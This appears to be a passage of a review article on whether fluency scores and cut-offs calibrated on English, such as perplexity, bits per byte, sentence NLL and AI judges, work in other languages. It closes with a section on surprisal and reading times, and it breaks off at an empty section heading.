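# Multilingual generation quality: do fluency measures calibrated on English work in other languages?

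## What fluency scores and cut-offs are, and how they can fail in a new language

A fluency score is a number that represents how well written a text is. Developers of language models, the programs behind chatbots and much machine translation, compute these scores automatically because they handle far more text than people could read. They use the scores to choose web pages for training, compare models, and keep poor output from users. Often they set a cut-off, which many papers call a threshold, and accept only texts that score above it. Researchers developed most of these scores, and chose most of the cut-offs, using English text. A given score may or may not indicate the same quality in Finnish or Hindi, and this may depend on the kind of score.

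### Fluency, naturalness and correctness

Fluency concerns the form of a text, not whether its content is right, so the sentence "Sydney is the capital of Australia" is fluent even though it is false. *A Survey of Evaluation Metrics Used for NLG Systems* (2020), a review of methods for scoring machine-written text, defines fluency as correct grammar, word choice and spelling, and treats the adequacy of the information as a separate quality.

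To be natural, a text must also be worded as a native speaker would plausibly have written it. Zhang (2024), in *The correlation between nativelike selection and prototypicality*, repeats a 1983 example from the linguists Pawley and Syder: "I want to marry you" and "I wish to be wedded to you" are both grammatical, but English speakers say the former. What counts as natural also varies by language. Zhang compared customer reviews of one dish soap in Britain, China and Japan. British buyers called the scent "lovely" or "amazing", which would be awkward in Chinese and Japanese, while the everyday Chinese compliment *bucuo*, "not bad", is rare or awkward in the other two languages.

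In practice, many researchers combine the two ideas. *Fluent Alignment with Disfluent Judges* (Samuel, Øvrelid and colleagues, 2025) defines fluency as whatever makes a text natural, grammatical and easy to read, regardless of factual accuracy. Others don't define it. According to *Rubrik's Cube* (2025), studies of machine translation almost never told human raters what fluency meant, and the automatic metrics were proxies for this undefined quality.

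A text can become less natural while staying mostly grammatical. In *Generating Adversarial Texts for Machine Translation via GRPO* (2026), a model rewrote English sentences to make them hard to translate, and people rated their grammaticality and naturalness separately. Naturalness fell moderately, while grammaticality changed only a little. A score that measured only grammar would have missed much of this loss in quality.

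### The families of measure

Some scores come from a language model's probabilities, with more probable wording scoring better. Surface counts, such as the number of repeated lines, average word length or the number of different words, need no model, but they still need care outside English. *Text Generation in Low-Resource Languages Using Human-Curated Vocabularies* (2026) measures vocabulary diversity by counting only words of the target language, because a text that slips into another language would otherwise score as more diverse. Other metrics compare the text with a reference, usually a human-written translation or summary. BLEU, the best known, counts the short word sequences that the two share, while newer metrics use trained models to compare meaning.

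AI judges and reward models score a text directly. *Lower-Resource, Higher Scores* (Zhou, Resck and colleagues, 2026) describes an AI judge as a language model prompted to give a rating, for instance from 1 to 5, and a reward model as one trained to output a continuous score. Developers train reward models on human preferences and use them to steer other models. Finally, human raters can score texts. In the largest human rating effort considered here, *MENLO* (Whitehouse, Ruder and colleagues, 2025), native speakers rated responses from 1 to 5 in 47 language varieties, with separate ratings for fluency and factuality. The fluency raters agreed closely, scoring 0.82 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance.

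*What Are We Measuring in NLG?* (Yang, Feldhus and colleagues, 2026) examined 3,334 papers on text generation from 2020 to 2025. About 95% used automatic metrics. The share using AI judges rose from under 1% before 2023 to 46% in 2025, when it overtook the share using human raters (43%). Only 254 of the 679 papers that used AI judges explicitly compared them with people. In those comparisons, AI judges' scores agreed moderately well with human ratings of overall quality, but for fluency the median correlation was around 0.4 or lower.

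Writing well and judging writing are different skills, which helps explain that weakness. *M-GATE* (2026), a multilingual test of grammar and translation, found most models competent at preserving meaning in well-resourced languages but near chance at deciding whether a sentence was grammatical. They tended to accept bad sentences more often than they rejected good ones. An AI judge with this tendency will be lenient, and it may not be equally lenient in every language.

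### Tokens, probability and perplexity

A language model does not read words as such. A tokenizer first splits the text into tokens, which may be whole words, pieces of words or, for unfamiliar scripts, single bytes. The model then gives each token a probability, given the tokens before it. Because multiplying many small probabilities produces unwieldy numbers, researchers take logarithms and add them up. With the sign reversed, the sum is the negative log-likelihood (NLL), the model's total surprise at the text:

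NLL = −[ln P(t₁) + ln P(t₂ | t₁) + … + ln P(tₙ | t₁, …, tₙ₋₁)]

Perplexity is the exponential of the average surprise per token:

perplexity = exp(NLL / n)

Suppose a tokenizer splits "Dogs bark loudly" into three tokens, and the model gives them probabilities of 1/8, 1/2 and 1/4. Their surprises are 2.08, 0.69 and 1.39, so the NLL is 4.16 and the average is 1.39. The perplexity is exp(1.39), or 4, which means the model was as uncertain on average as if each token were one of four equally likely options. Lower perplexity means the text was more predictable to the model, and users of the measure usually take this as a sign of greater fluency.

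Dividing by n makes perplexity depend on how the tokenizer splits the text. If another tokenizer cut the same sentence into six pieces and the total surprise stayed at 4.16, the perplexity would drop to 2. For comparisons between languages, *Apples to Apples?* (2026) therefore recommends total NLL on parallel text, which has the same content in each language.

Even within one language, a probable sentence can be ungrammatical. Wang, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *Implicit Representations of Grammaticality in Language Models*, contrast "The key to the cabinets are on the table", a common slip, with a long, grammatical sentence about a key so rusted that it would not fit the keyhole. People are almost certainly more likely to produce the ungrammatical sentence, because the grammatical one says something complicated and unusual. Probability depends on how familiar the content is as well as on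 grammar, which makes a probability cut-off hard to set.

### Why the same content gives different numbers

Languages can use different numbers of words to express the same content. Finnish *talossani* is one word where English needs three, "in my house". *Apples to Apples?* draws on a corpus of about 2.34 million sentences with translations into ten languages. The English text has 19.1 million words, or about 8.2 per sentence, while the Finnish has 12.0 million, or about 5.1 per sentence. A minimum sentence length in words would therefore reject more of the Finnish text than of the English, even though the content is the same. Finnish words are also longer on average because each expresses more.

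Inflection, which changes word endings to mark case, tense or number, also multiplies word forms. A noun that has two common forms in English may have dozens in Finnish. This raises counts of distinct words and leaves a model fewer examples of each form to learn from. Tokenizers can make this worse by splitting words at points that do not match their meaningful parts.

Text encoding also complicates comparisons between languages. Computers store text as bytes, and under UTF-8, the usual standard, an English letter takes one byte, an Arabic character two and a Chinese character three (Shani, Reif and colleagues, 2026, in the survey *The Roots of Performance Disparity in Multilingual Language Models*). *Tokka-Bench* (2026), which compares tokenizers on two megabytes of text per language, acknowledges that two megabytes hold different amounts of text in different scripts, so its figures are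 most reliable for comparisons within a language. Dividing by characters does not solve this, because a Chinese character carries more meaning than a Latin letter.

Researchers disagree about how much of the gap in performance between languages reflects real difficulty and how much is an artefact of measurement. Cotterell and colleagues reported in 2018 that, across 21 languages, models did worse on those with richer inflection, and that the effect largely vanished once words were reduced to their dictionary forms. Shani and colleagues conclude from later evidence that the gaps rarely come from the languages themselves. When researchers control for tokenization and for how much content a model has seen in each language, inflection predicts performance much less well, and the gaps often shrink. Either way, the problem remains for anyone setting a cut-off, because the scores developers compute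 in practice still contain these effects.

### Order, level and cut-off

A fluency score may still rank texts correctly within a new language, but its average and how widely scores vary around it may not match those in English. A cut-off depends on the average and the variation as well as the ranking, so one set on English can fail in the new language even when the ranking is correct.

Restaurant ratings show how a cut-off can fail even when the scores rank things correctly. Zhou and colleagues observe that 3.5 stars can mark a top restaurant on the Japanese site Tabelog, while 4.5 is ordinary on Google Maps in the United States. Even if both sites ranked restaurants in the same order, a rule of "four stars or more" could exclude top restaurants on Tabelog.

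In an invented example, English texts have normally distributed scores with a mean of 70 and a standard deviation of 10. A cut-off of 60 is one standard deviation below the mean and accepts about 84% of texts. Equally good texts in language B have scores with the same spread but a mean of 62. The cut-off is only 0.2 standard deviations below that mean, so it accepts about 58%. Rejections rise from 16 in every 100 texts to 42, even though the scores rank texts perfectly within each language. A check that only tests whether the better of two texts in the same language scores higher would miss this problem. Zhou and colleagues found this pattern in real evaluators, with acceptance rates up to 43 percentage points apart.

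A difference in spread can also make a cut-off fail, even if the mean stays the same. If scores in language C averaged 70 with a standard deviation of 5, the cut-off of 60 would accept nearly 98% of texts.

*Parameter-Efficient Adaptation of Large Language Models to a Low-Resource Agglutinative Language* (2026) gives a real example of a changed spread in Bashkir, a Turkic language of Russia. Native speakers' average scores ranged from 1.16 to 3.82, while AI judges' averages ranged only from 1.89 to 2.89. If the cut-off were an average of 3, nothing would pass on the AI judges' scores, including work that native speakers scored well above 3. The AI judges also rated the small, old model GPT-2 above YandexGPT-5-Lite-8B on correctness of the language, while native speakers rated YandexGPT-5-Lite-8B higher.

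Ranking texts correctly is easier in some comparisons than in others. Wang and colleagues tested the model Gemma-2-9B on Dutch sentences. Given two nearly identical sentences, one of them ungrammatical, the model assigned the correct one a higher probability 86% of the time. When the researchers compared any acceptable sentence with any unacceptable one, the figure fell to 63%, where chance is 50%. Using a cut-off involves the harder task, because the same threshold applies to unrelated texts. Similarly, Whitehouse and colleagues tested eight AI judges from 2025 and found that they agreed with people about which of two responses was better 10 to 18 percentage points more often when they graded the two side by side instead of one at a time. A judge applying a cut-off to a single text has no second response to compare it with.

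### Worse text or a biased measure

Psychologists met this problem long ago with questionnaires given in several languages. They call the condition for comparing scores measurement invariance: as *Lost in Translation* (2026), a study of bias scores across languages, puts it, the test must measure the same thing in both versions. In simple form:

score = a + b × quality + noise

Here b is how strongly the score responds to quality, and a is the starting level. *Position* (2025), a critique of giving human psychological tests to language models, distinguishes strong invariance from the weaker metric invariance. Under strong invariance, both a and b match across groups. Under metric invariance, b matches but a may differ. Language B in the invented example meets only the weaker condition because its a is eight points lower. A cut-off of 52 would restore the 84% acceptance rate.

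Lowering the cut-off for B assumes that the texts in B are as good as the English ones. If the measure were sound and the texts were worse, the means would still be 70 and 62 and the acceptance rates at the English cut-off would still be 84% and 58%, but the lower cut-off would admit poor text that the English one rightly excludes. The scores alone are not enough to tell whether the measure is biased or the texts are worse. Setting each language's cut-off to accept the same share of texts has the same problem, because it assumes equal quality in every language.

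One solution is to score texts whose quality is known to be equal. Parallel texts have the same content but may not be equally natural. Samuel and colleagues point out that even professional translators produce translationese, wording that shows traces of the original language. *XQ-MEval* (2026) controls quality more directly by comparing translations with the same number of errors, although these are equal in quality only if the errors are about equally serious.

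The other way is to ask native speakers. They can judge naturalness, which error counts largely leave out, but different people rate Finnish and Hindi, and one group may be stricter than the other even when raters within each language agree closely. Whitehouse and colleagues tried to limit this problem with detailed rubrics, screening tests and one or two trained experts per language. Such precautions matter more for setting a cut-off, where raters in every language must mean the same thing by "good enough", than for checking order, where raters need only say which of two texts is better.

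## Perplexity: why an English-only model scores Russian better than English

*Apples to Apples?* reports a test of GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI trained on English text and released in 2019. The model scored the same sentences in English, Chinese, Arabic and Russian, taken from FLORES-200, a collection of professional translations covering more than 200 languages. Perplexity, on which a lower value usually counts as more fluent, was 49.77 for English and 9.45 for Russian. Taken at face value, these scores mean that the Russian sentences were far more fluent than the English ones.

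A grammar test on pairs of nearly identical sentences gave the opposite result. GPT-2 gave the grammatical sentence the higher probability in 97% of the English pairs but only 43% of the Russian ones.

| Language | Perplexity | NLL per token | NLL per sentence | Tokens per sentence | Grammar test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 49.77 | 3.91 | 99.34 | about 25 | 0.97 |
| Chinese | 32.83 | 3.49 | 277.67 | about 80 | 0.54 |
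| Arabic | 12.22 | 2.50 | 251.00 | about 100 | 0.50 |
| Russian | 9.45 | 2.25 | 248.56 | about 110 | 0.43 |

(The Chinese grammar score comes from a separate test of Chinese verb phrases.)

The NLL per sentence agrees with the grammar test, with English far ahead and the other three languages close together. Perplexity reverses the order because it averages over tokens. Dividing the NLL per sentence by the NLL per token gives the number of tokens per sentence, about 25 for English (99.34 / 3.91) and about 110 for Russian (248.56 / 2.25). The Russian sentence has two and a half times the total NLL, but the tokenizer splits it into more than four times as many tokens, so its NLL per token is lower.

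GPT-2's tokenizer has about 50,000 tokens, most of them English words and parts of words. It has few long pieces of Russian, so it breaks Russian words into single letters or even bytes. Each of these small pieces is fairly easy to predict because there are few alternatives. Suppose a program gave each of the 33 letters in the Russian alphabet the same probability. Ignoring spaces and punctuation, its perplexity would be 33, which is better than GPT-2's score on English. If a tokenizer then split each letter into its two bytes, perplexity would fall to the square root of 33, about 5.7, although the program would be no better at Russian.

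A filter that accepted only texts with a perplexity below 20 would reject the average English sentence in this test and accept the average Russian one. A different cut-off for Russian would not fix the filter, because a cut-off is useful only if better texts tend to score better. That ranking did not carry over from English to Russian, where GPT-2 gave the ungrammatical sentence a higher probability than the grammatical one slightly more often than not.

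Few people would now choose an English-only model to score Russian, but some researchers still compare perplexities across languages as if they measured fluency. *Parallel Universes, Parallel Languages* (2026), a study of machine-edited texts in several languages, does this with the sentence pairs in XNLI and describes the Hindi sentences as the most fluent and the English ones as the least. Differences in tokenization are a more likely explanation for this ranking. The English sentences are the originals, so if the ranking reflected fluency, the translations into every other language would be more fluent than their source.

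### Dividing by something other than tokens

Several other measures start from the same total surprise. Researchers usually convert it to bits, by dividing the NLL by ln 2 (about 0.69), and then scale it in different ways:

bits per byte = total bits / bytes in the text

bits per character = total bits / characters in the text

bits per English character = total bits / characters in the English version

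information parity = total bits for the English version / total bits for the text

Sentence NLL is the undivided total. The "sentence" can also be a paragraph or a document, as long as its content is the same in every language.

Mean reciprocal rank works differently. At each step the model ranks its whole vocabulary from the most to the least probable token, and the measure uses only the position r of the correct one:

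mean reciprocal rank = (1/r₁ + 1/r₂ + … + 1/rₙ) / n

A correct token ranked first counts as 1 and one ranked tenth counts as 0.1, whatever their probabilities. Higher is better for this measure and for information parity, while lower is better for the rest.

Counting characters is a problem because languages use different numbers of letters for the same sound. *Are All Languages Equally Hard to Language-Model?* (Cotterell, Mielke and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of the Czech word *puč* and its German equivalent *Putsch*. Czech writes the final sound with one letter and German with four. If a model needed 12 bits for each word, it would score 4 bits per character in Czech and 2 in German, although it had predicted both equally well.

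The same thing happened in Cotterell and colleagues' data, which came from the proceedings of the European Parliament in 21 languages. French scored 0.78 bits per character and English 0.85, but French looked easier to predict only because the French versions were longer. They therefore proposed bits per English character, which divides the total bits for every version of a speech by the length of the English one. On that measure French rose to 0.92 while English stayed at 0.85. Using another language's length instead wouldn't change the comparison, since it would multiply all the scores by the same constant.

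Chinese has the opposite problem to German because it uses few characters, so its bits per character are high. Counting bytes helps a little, but Chinese text is short in bytes even at three bytes per character. Khmer characters also take three bytes each, but Khmer spells words out by sound, so its texts are long in bytes and its bits per byte are low.

Mean reciprocal rank favours small vocabularies, because the correct token cannot rank as low in a shorter list of candidates. Like perplexity, it is also unreliable on text split into very small tokens. In the GPT-2 test, it was 0.51 for Russian and 0.43 for English, so Russian again scored better.

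Information parity, which Tsvetkov and Kipnis proposed in 2024, avoids these problems because it is a ratio of two totals. For GPT-2 on Russian, the ratio is 99.34 / 248.56, or 0.40. A ratio of 1 would mean that the model predicted both versions equally well. *Do Chinese models speak Chinese languages?* (2025) used information parity to compare Chinese and Western models, with English as the reference because all the models were good at English.

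Parity can be misleading when a model's English changes, because the English total is the reference. Suppose a model's total is 100 for English and 125 for Finnish, so its parity is 0.80. If further training on Finnish text damages its English and raises the English total to 120, parity rises to 0.96 even if the Finnish total stays at 125. *Outgrowing the Curse of Multilinguality* (2025), which adapts models to single languages, addresses this by taking the English total from one fixed English model.

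### Fifty models trained on the same sentences

GPT-2 was trained on far more English than any other language, so its scores reflect both the measure's bias and the model's gaps in other languages. The main experiment in *Apples to Apples?* separates the two by using 50 small models, each trained on one language. There were five models each for Arabic, Chinese, English, Finnish, French, German, Korean, Polish, Russian and Turkish, with vocabularies of 8,192 to 81,920 tokens. All the models were trained on the paper's ten-language parallel corpus, so no language had an advantage in content.

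If a measure reflects how well a model has learned its language, counts of tokens, bytes or characters alone should not predict the measure's ranking. The test was a rank correlation, which is 0 when two orders are unrelated, 1 when they are identical and −1 when one is the reverse of the other. The results below are for FLORES-200.

| Measure | What it favours | Compared with | Rank correlation |
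|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | small vocabularies and finely split text | tokens | −0.93 |
| Mean reciprocal rank | small vocabularies | tokens | 0.89 |
| Bits per byte | languages that take many bytes | bytes | −0.94 |
| Bits per character | languages with long spellings | characters | −0.81 |
| Sentence NLL | no clear pattern | tokens | −0.19 |
| | | bytes | 0.14 |
| | | characters | −0.38 |

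Because lower perplexity is better, −0.93 means that models whose tokenizers produced more tokens almost always scored better. Vocabulary size largely determined the perplexity ranking, and language hardly mattered. Chinese ranked last on both bits per byte and bits per character. Six larger models, each trained on about 400 million words of Arabic, Chinese or English, showed the same biases. Bits per English character and information parity were not tested, but they rescale sentence NLL, so they should give the same order as NLL when the English reference is fixed.

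None of the correlations for sentence NLL was statistically significant. That is good evidence against a bias for tokens, where the calculation used all 50 models. The evidence is weaker for bytes and characters, where the calculation used only ten points, one average per language. With ten points, a correlation has to reach about 0.65 to be significant, so the −0.38 for characters could be chance or a modest real bias.

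A further check used large multilingual models, including BLOOM, whose developers documented its training data. That data was 31.3% English, 18.3% Chinese and under 1% Arabic, with no Russian. If more data makes a model better at a language, the order from best to worst should be English, Chinese, Arabic, Russian. Sentence NLL gave this order for BLOOM models with 1.1 billion and 7.1 billion parameters. Perplexity ranked Russian first, as it had with GPT-2, and bits per byte and bits per character ranked Chinese last. Four languages can be ordered in 24 ways, so the match is unlikely to be luck, though the two BLOOM models share their training data and so are not independent evidence.

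With sentence NLL, a higher total for one version of a speech can still mean either that the model is worse at that language or that the version contains more information, as Cotterell and colleagues pointed out. Mielke, Cotterell and colleagues (2019), in *What Kind of Language Is Hard to Language-Model?*, note that English almost forces a speaker to mark whether a noun is singular or plural, while some other languages require speakers to mark how they know what they are saying. A faithful translation into such a language adds information that the English leaves out, which would raise even a perfect model's NLL. *Apples to Apples?* accepts this but treats it as a property of languages that no comparison can avoid, unlike bias from a tokenizer or text encoding.

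The ranking of languages can also change as models improve. In 2018, Cotterell and colleagues reported a rank correlation of 0.59 between rich inflection and worse scores. A year later, with better models and the same 21 languages, Mielke and colleagues found correlations of only 0.09 and 0.11, neither significant. Finnish, an outlier in the earlier results, had become much easier to predict. So a high sentence NLL may reflect the models of the time more than the language, even when the unit of comparison is fair.

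### The case for bits per byte

In their survey, Shani and colleagues recommend measures at the level of characters, bytes or morphemes (the smallest meaningful parts of words) as more robust than perplexity. The number of bytes in a test set doesn't depend on the tokenizer. Bits per byte also needs no translations, so it works for any text in any language.

The same survey acknowledges that differences in encoding and writing system distort comparisons even after this correction. The correlation of −0.94 between bits per byte and text length suggests that this distortion determines most of the ranking. The recommendation therefore works much better for comparing two models on the same Finnish text than for comparing Finnish with Chinese.

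Even on a single text, bits per byte is not entirely neutral. Schaeffer and Koyejo (2026), in *Tokenizer Myths and Where to Find Them*, calculated it for models that had learned nothing and gave every token in their vocabulary the same probability. For such a model,

bits per byte = tokens per byte × log₂(vocabulary size)

A larger vocabulary lowers the first factor, because the tokens are longer, and raises the second, because there are more tokens to choose from. The two changes do not cancel out. On English web text, an untrained model's best score was 3.24, with a vocabulary of about 24,000 tokens, compared with 3.93 with a vocabulary of about a million. The tokenizer improves the score even before training, because it has already picked out common strings of letters from real text.

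The head start also differs between languages. At the best vocabulary size for each, untrained models scored 3.24 in English, 2.58 in Hindi and 1.83 in Russian. The texts were not translations of each other, but byte counts explain the size of the gap between English and Russian. Judging from these scores, an average token covered about 4.5 bytes of English and 9.2 bytes of Russian, where most letters take two bytes. Dividing by bytes therefore makes Russian look nearly twice as predictable as English, even when the model is untrained.

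Schaeffer and Koyejo also tested whether models with lower bits per byte perform better. They trained 85 versions of one model on the same documents with different tokenizers, then compared bits per byte with scores on BLiMP, an English grammar test made of sentence pairs. The correlation was 0.02, with a 95% interval from −0.27 to 0.31. The models differed only in their tokenizers and what followed from them, so they may have been about equally good at grammar, which would leave little variation in scores to correlate with bits per byte. The result also applies to sentence NLL, because when every model scores the same sentences, bits per byte is the total NLL divided by a constant.

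Schaeffer and Koyejo go on to prove that no measure can have all of three desirable properties:

- Only the true probabilities of the language get the best expected score.
- Two systems that give every text the same probability get the same score.
- Untrained models get the same score whatever their tokenizer.

Bits per byte and total NLL on a fixed text both have the first two properties but lack the third. Subtracting each tokenizer's untrained score would remove the head start, but two systems that made identical predictions could then score differently. Which score to use depends on whether a developer wants to know how well a system predicts text or how much its model has learned since training began.

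### Can a paraphrase reverse the comparison?

Comparing totals on parallel text assumes that the translations are interchangeable. Poelman and de Lhoneux (2026) object in *Form and Meaning in Intrinsic Multilingual Evaluations* that a language model assigns probability to particular words, not to meanings, and that the same content can be worded in many ways. They repeat an invented example from an earlier paper, *Confounding Factors in Relating Model Performance to Morphology* (2025). A Spanish model has a perplexity of 20 on *Sabe jugar al ajedrez*. An English model has 22 on "Do you know how to play chess" and 18 on "Can you play chess". Both English sentences are valid translations, but English seems harder than Spanish with the first and easier with the second.

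To see how often this happens, Poelman and de Lhoneux trained small models on European Parliament proceedings and tested them on 1,997 English news passages, each with four German versions written by people. Two versions were independent translations, and the other two reworded these translations as much as possible. The comparison was consistent if all four German versions scored better than the English or all four scored worse. Otherwise, the result depended on which German version a researcher used.

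About half the comparisons were inconsistent. The rate was 47% for NLL with separate English and German models, 51% with one multilingual model, and 50–52% for bits per character and mean reciprocal rank. A single-sentence comparison between English and German is therefore close to worthless.

Averaging over the whole test set removed the problem at first. NLL was 6.91 for English and between 6.43 and 6.64 for the four German sets, so German looked easier whichever set was used. Poelman and de Lhoneux then sorted the German versions of each passage by score, putting the most predictable in one set and the least predictable in another. The German averages now ranged from 5.89 to 7.23, with English in between, so a researcher with only one of these sets could conclude that either language is easier to model, depending on the set.

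This shows that the order can reverse, but not that it is likely to. No translator picks the version that is most predictable under a particular language model almost 2,000 times in a row, and the four original, human-written sets all gave the same order. The measure also differs, because what Poelman and de Lhoneux call NLL is an average per token. It therefore has the same weakness as perplexity, and their paraphrase experiment did not include sentence totals.

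*Apples to Apples?* replies that paraphrases often differ in meaning, so a model has no reason to give them equal probabilities. "Can you play chess?" might be about whether someone has a board with them or is free to play, while "Do you know how to play chess?" is only about the rules. Translators have less freedom than people trying to reword a sentence as much as they can.

The researchers then repeated the test with their own English and German models, using only the two independent translations, not the rewrites. They also built an easiest and a hardest German set by choosing between the two translations of each passage. English scored better than all four German sets on sentence NLL. On perplexity, NLL per token and mean reciprocal rank, the choice of German set could change which language scored better, especially with vocabularies of about 33,000 tokens or more. Bits per byte and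 bits per character also ranked the languages the same way for every German set, but their ranking differed from that of sentence NLL, and their consistency is weak evidence of quality because they mostly track the length of the text.

To find out how much text a comparison needs, they drew 15 random samples at each of several sizes. With 1 to 100 sentences, whether English or German ranked higher changed from sample to sample. The ranking settled at around 500 sentences. FLORES-200, with about 2,000, is large enough by that standard, but a developer with a few dozen translated test prompts has too few to compare languages.

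The reply only partly answers the objection. It covers only English and German, which are closely related and use nearly the same alphabet. Choosing the easier of two translations is also a weaker test than choosing the easiest of four versions, two of them deliberate rewrites. According to the paper, the easiest German set might have scored better than English if the rewrites had been included. 500 sentences may also not be enough for two languages whose totals are closer together.

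Older evidence gives an idea of how much the translator matters. Mielke and colleagues scored 106 Bibles in 62 languages and gave each one a difficulty d, using a model in which

sentence NLL = information in the verse × exp(d) × noise

Across all the Bibles, d had a standard deviation of 0.076, or about 8% in surprise. Among 11 German Bibles, and among 11 French ones, it was about 0.05, or 5%. Bible translations vary unusually widely in style, from archaic to colloquial, and among four English translations of the same modern texts it was only 0.01. A gap of a few percent between two languages could therefore come from the translators. GPT-2's total for Russian was 150% higher than for English, which is too large a gap for the choice of translator to explain.

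Translation might also bias the comparison if translated sentences are simpler than original ones. Cotterell and colleagues raised this as a possible flaw in their own study. Mielke and colleagues compared the two kinds of sentence in the parliamentary proceedings, and original sentences seemed about 3% more surprising. But the models had been trained mostly on translations, which made translated text easier for them to predict. When the researchers trained new models on equal amounts of both, the difference fell to −0.4%, with an uncertainty of about 2% either way. This removes one reason to distrust sentence NLL, though the study tested only recurrent networks, an older type of model, and only speeches.

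### No cut-off for a free answer

Sentence NLL is the best of these measures for comparing how well models predict different languages, but it works only on texts with the same content. A chatbot's answer to a question in Hindi has no English version to compare it with, and its total NLL depends on how much it says as well as on how well it is written. At GPT-2's average of about 99 per English sentence, a good answer of ten sentences would total nearly 1,000, while a clumsy answer of one sentence might total 150. A cut-off on the total would therefore mostly select short answers. Dividing by length would fix that, but the developer would have to measure length in tokens, bytes or characters, which would bring back the biases between languages.

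Parallel text can still help set a perplexity cut-off. A developer could score the same translated sentences in every language and set each language's cut-off at the point where 95% of them pass. This would correct for differences in score levels between languages, provided that the translations were equally natural and the chatbot's answers resembled them in style and subject. It would not make the model better at distinguishing good text from bad. For GPT-2 in Russian, such a cut-off would accept 95% of the professional translations and, judging by the grammar test, probably about the same share of ungrammatical versions of them.

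## Reading times: whether predictable text is easier to read in Japanese as in English

Part of the case for perplexity as a fluency measure comes from psychology. People spend less time on words they can predict, so a text with low perplexity might also be easy to read. John Hale and Roger Levy developed this idea in the 2000s as surprisal theory, which holds that a word's reading time increases with its surprisal, the negative log-probability from which perplexity is calculated.

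Within each of more than a dozen languages, researchers have found that people read words with high surprisal more slowly than words with low surprisal. They have also tested a separate claim, that models with lower perplexity give surprisals that predict reading times better. This seemed at first to hold in English and fail in Japanese, but researchers later found that it fails for large models in English too, and that in Mandarin whether it holds depends on the text.

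### How researchers measure the link

Most of the data come from eye trackers, which record how long a reader looks at each word. Gaze duration, the most common measure, is the time a reader spends on a word before first looking away from it. First fixation covers only the initial look, while total reading time includes any later return to the word. In self-paced reading, participants instead press a button to reveal each word, and a computer times the presses.

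Long and rare words take longer to read in any context, so researchers first fit a regression that predicts reading time from length and frequency alone. They then add surprisal:

reading time = a + b₁ × length + b₂ × log frequency + b₃ × surprisal + noise

Most versions also include the properties of the previous word or two, because a difficult word can slow the reader on the next one. The gain in fit compares how probable the observed reading times are under the two regressions:

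gain in fit = log-likelihood with surprisal − log-likelihood without surprisal

A gain of zero means that the model's surprisals don't improve predictions of reading times beyond what length and frequency provide. Researchers can use the gain to compare models on the same dataset. Because its size also depends on the dataset, *On the Predictive Power of Neural Language Models* (2020) cautions against comparing results between datasets.

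Wilcox, Meister and colleagues (2023), in *Language Model Quality Correlates with Psychometric Predictive Power in Multiple Languages*, explain why a model with lower perplexity should do better. A model's average surprisal has two parts:

average surprisal = unpredictability of the language + the model's distance from the true probabilities

No model can remove a language's inherent unpredictability, so when two models score the same text in the same units, the one with the lower average surprisal is closer to the true probabilities. If readers' expectations also follow those probabilities, that model's surprisals should predict reading times better. Early studies of English mostly supported this, although Hao, Mendelsohn and colleagues (2020), in *Probabilistic Predictions of People Perusing*, reported exceptions among neural models.

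### English and Japanese in 2021

Kuribayashi, Oseki and colleagues (2021), in *Lower Perplexity is Not Always Human-Like*, ran the same test in English and Japanese. For English, they used 214,955 gaze durations from the Dundee Corpus, in which ten people read newspaper text. For Japanese, they used 6,009 data points from 218 sentences in BCCWJ-EyeTrack. Japanese writing has no spaces between words, so this corpus gives a time for each *bunsetsu*, a content word together with its particles, such as *kanojo-ga* ("she" plus a subject marker).

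The researchers compared 111 models per language. Of these, 108 were neural networks, either transformers (the design behind current chatbots) in two sizes or LSTMs, an older design. The researchers trained each type on all of the training data, a tenth of it and a hundredth of it, using three random starting points for each amount, and saved every model at four points during training. The other three were n-gram models, which predict a word from only the two, three or four words before it.

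In English, the rank correlation between perplexity and gain in fit was −0.87, so models with lower perplexity usually predicted gaze durations better. In Japanese, this was true only of the weaker models. The correlation was −0.68 among models with a perplexity above 400 but +0.53 among those below 400, where lower perplexity tended to mean a worse fit. The best predictor of Japanese reading was an LSTM trained on a tenth of the data for 1,000 of a possible 100,000 updates. Surprisal still improved the fit significantly for every Japanese model.

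Kuribayashi and colleagues attributed the difference to how evenly readers of each language spread their effort over a sentence. Relative to the average, gaze durations varied about 1.7 times as much in Japanese as in English. Japanese readers sped up towards the end of a sentence and spent less time on verbs and modifiers than on nouns. The researchers argued that training a model to give every next word a high probability flattens these differences. Consistent with this, the Japanese models whose surprisals differed most between nouns, verbs and modifiers also fitted gaze durations best. Below a perplexity of 400, these differences shrank as perplexity fell.

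This explanation has problems. A model gets the lowest average surprisal by matching the true probabilities, however uneven they are, so training does not push it towards equal surprisal everywhere. The shrinkage was also modest, with a rank correlation of 0.34. One uneven pattern grew stronger in models with lower perplexity, which better reproduced Japanese readers' tendency to find a phrase easier when more of its modifiers have come before it.

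Other explanations are possible. A *bunsetsu* contained 3.4 tokens on average, compared with 1.3 for an English word, and this difference could account for some of the extra variation in Japanese gaze durations. The two languages also differ in script, word order and much else, and 218 sentences are a small sample. Kuribayashi and colleagues acknowledged most of these limits and called for tests in more languages.

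### Larger models fail in English too

Oh and Schuler (2022) found a similar reversal in English in *Why Does Surprisal From Larger Transformer-Based Language Models Provide a Poorer Fit...* Without exception, larger models within each family had lower perplexity and fitted the reading times worse. They tested 17 models from the GPT-2, GPT-Neo and OPT families, with about 124 million to 66 billion parameters. The reading times came from the Dundee Corpus and from 181 people who read ten stories at their own pace.

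The errors were concentrated on nouns and adjectives, especially names. After "Elvis", a large model gives "Presley" a very high probability, but readers still need time to take in the name. Large models are trained on so much text that they predict rare words better than people do, so their surprisals are too low to account for the time people spend on those words.

In a later study, *Transformer-Based Language Model Surprisal Predicts Human Reading Times Best* (2023), Oh varied model size and training data separately. For most models of current size, the fit to reading times improved until they had been trained on about two billion tokens, then declined. This helps reconcile the English results, since the English models of 2021 were trained on only 114 million tokens. It does not explain the Japanese reversal, which appeared with just 146 million tokens.

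In *N-gram-like Language Models Predict Naturalistic Reading Time Best*, Michaelov and Levy (2026) propose that reading times mostly reflect simple statistics, such as how often one word follows another. Readers usually leave a word within a quarter of a second, probably before they have fully worked out how it fits the wider context. In the eye movements of 470 English readers, a word's frequency and its probability given only the previous word predicted reading times better than probabilities based on longer sequences. Neural models' surprisals predicted reading times best at about the stage of training when they most resembled these simple statistics.

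An earlier result from Japanese is consistent with this. In *Context Limitations Make Neural Language Models More Human-Like* (2022), a follow-up to the 2021 study, Kuribayashi and colleagues improved the fit to reading times in both English and Japanese by limiting how much of the preceding text the models could use. The models may therefore have differed from readers for a similar reason in each language.

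### Tests in ten to thirteen languages

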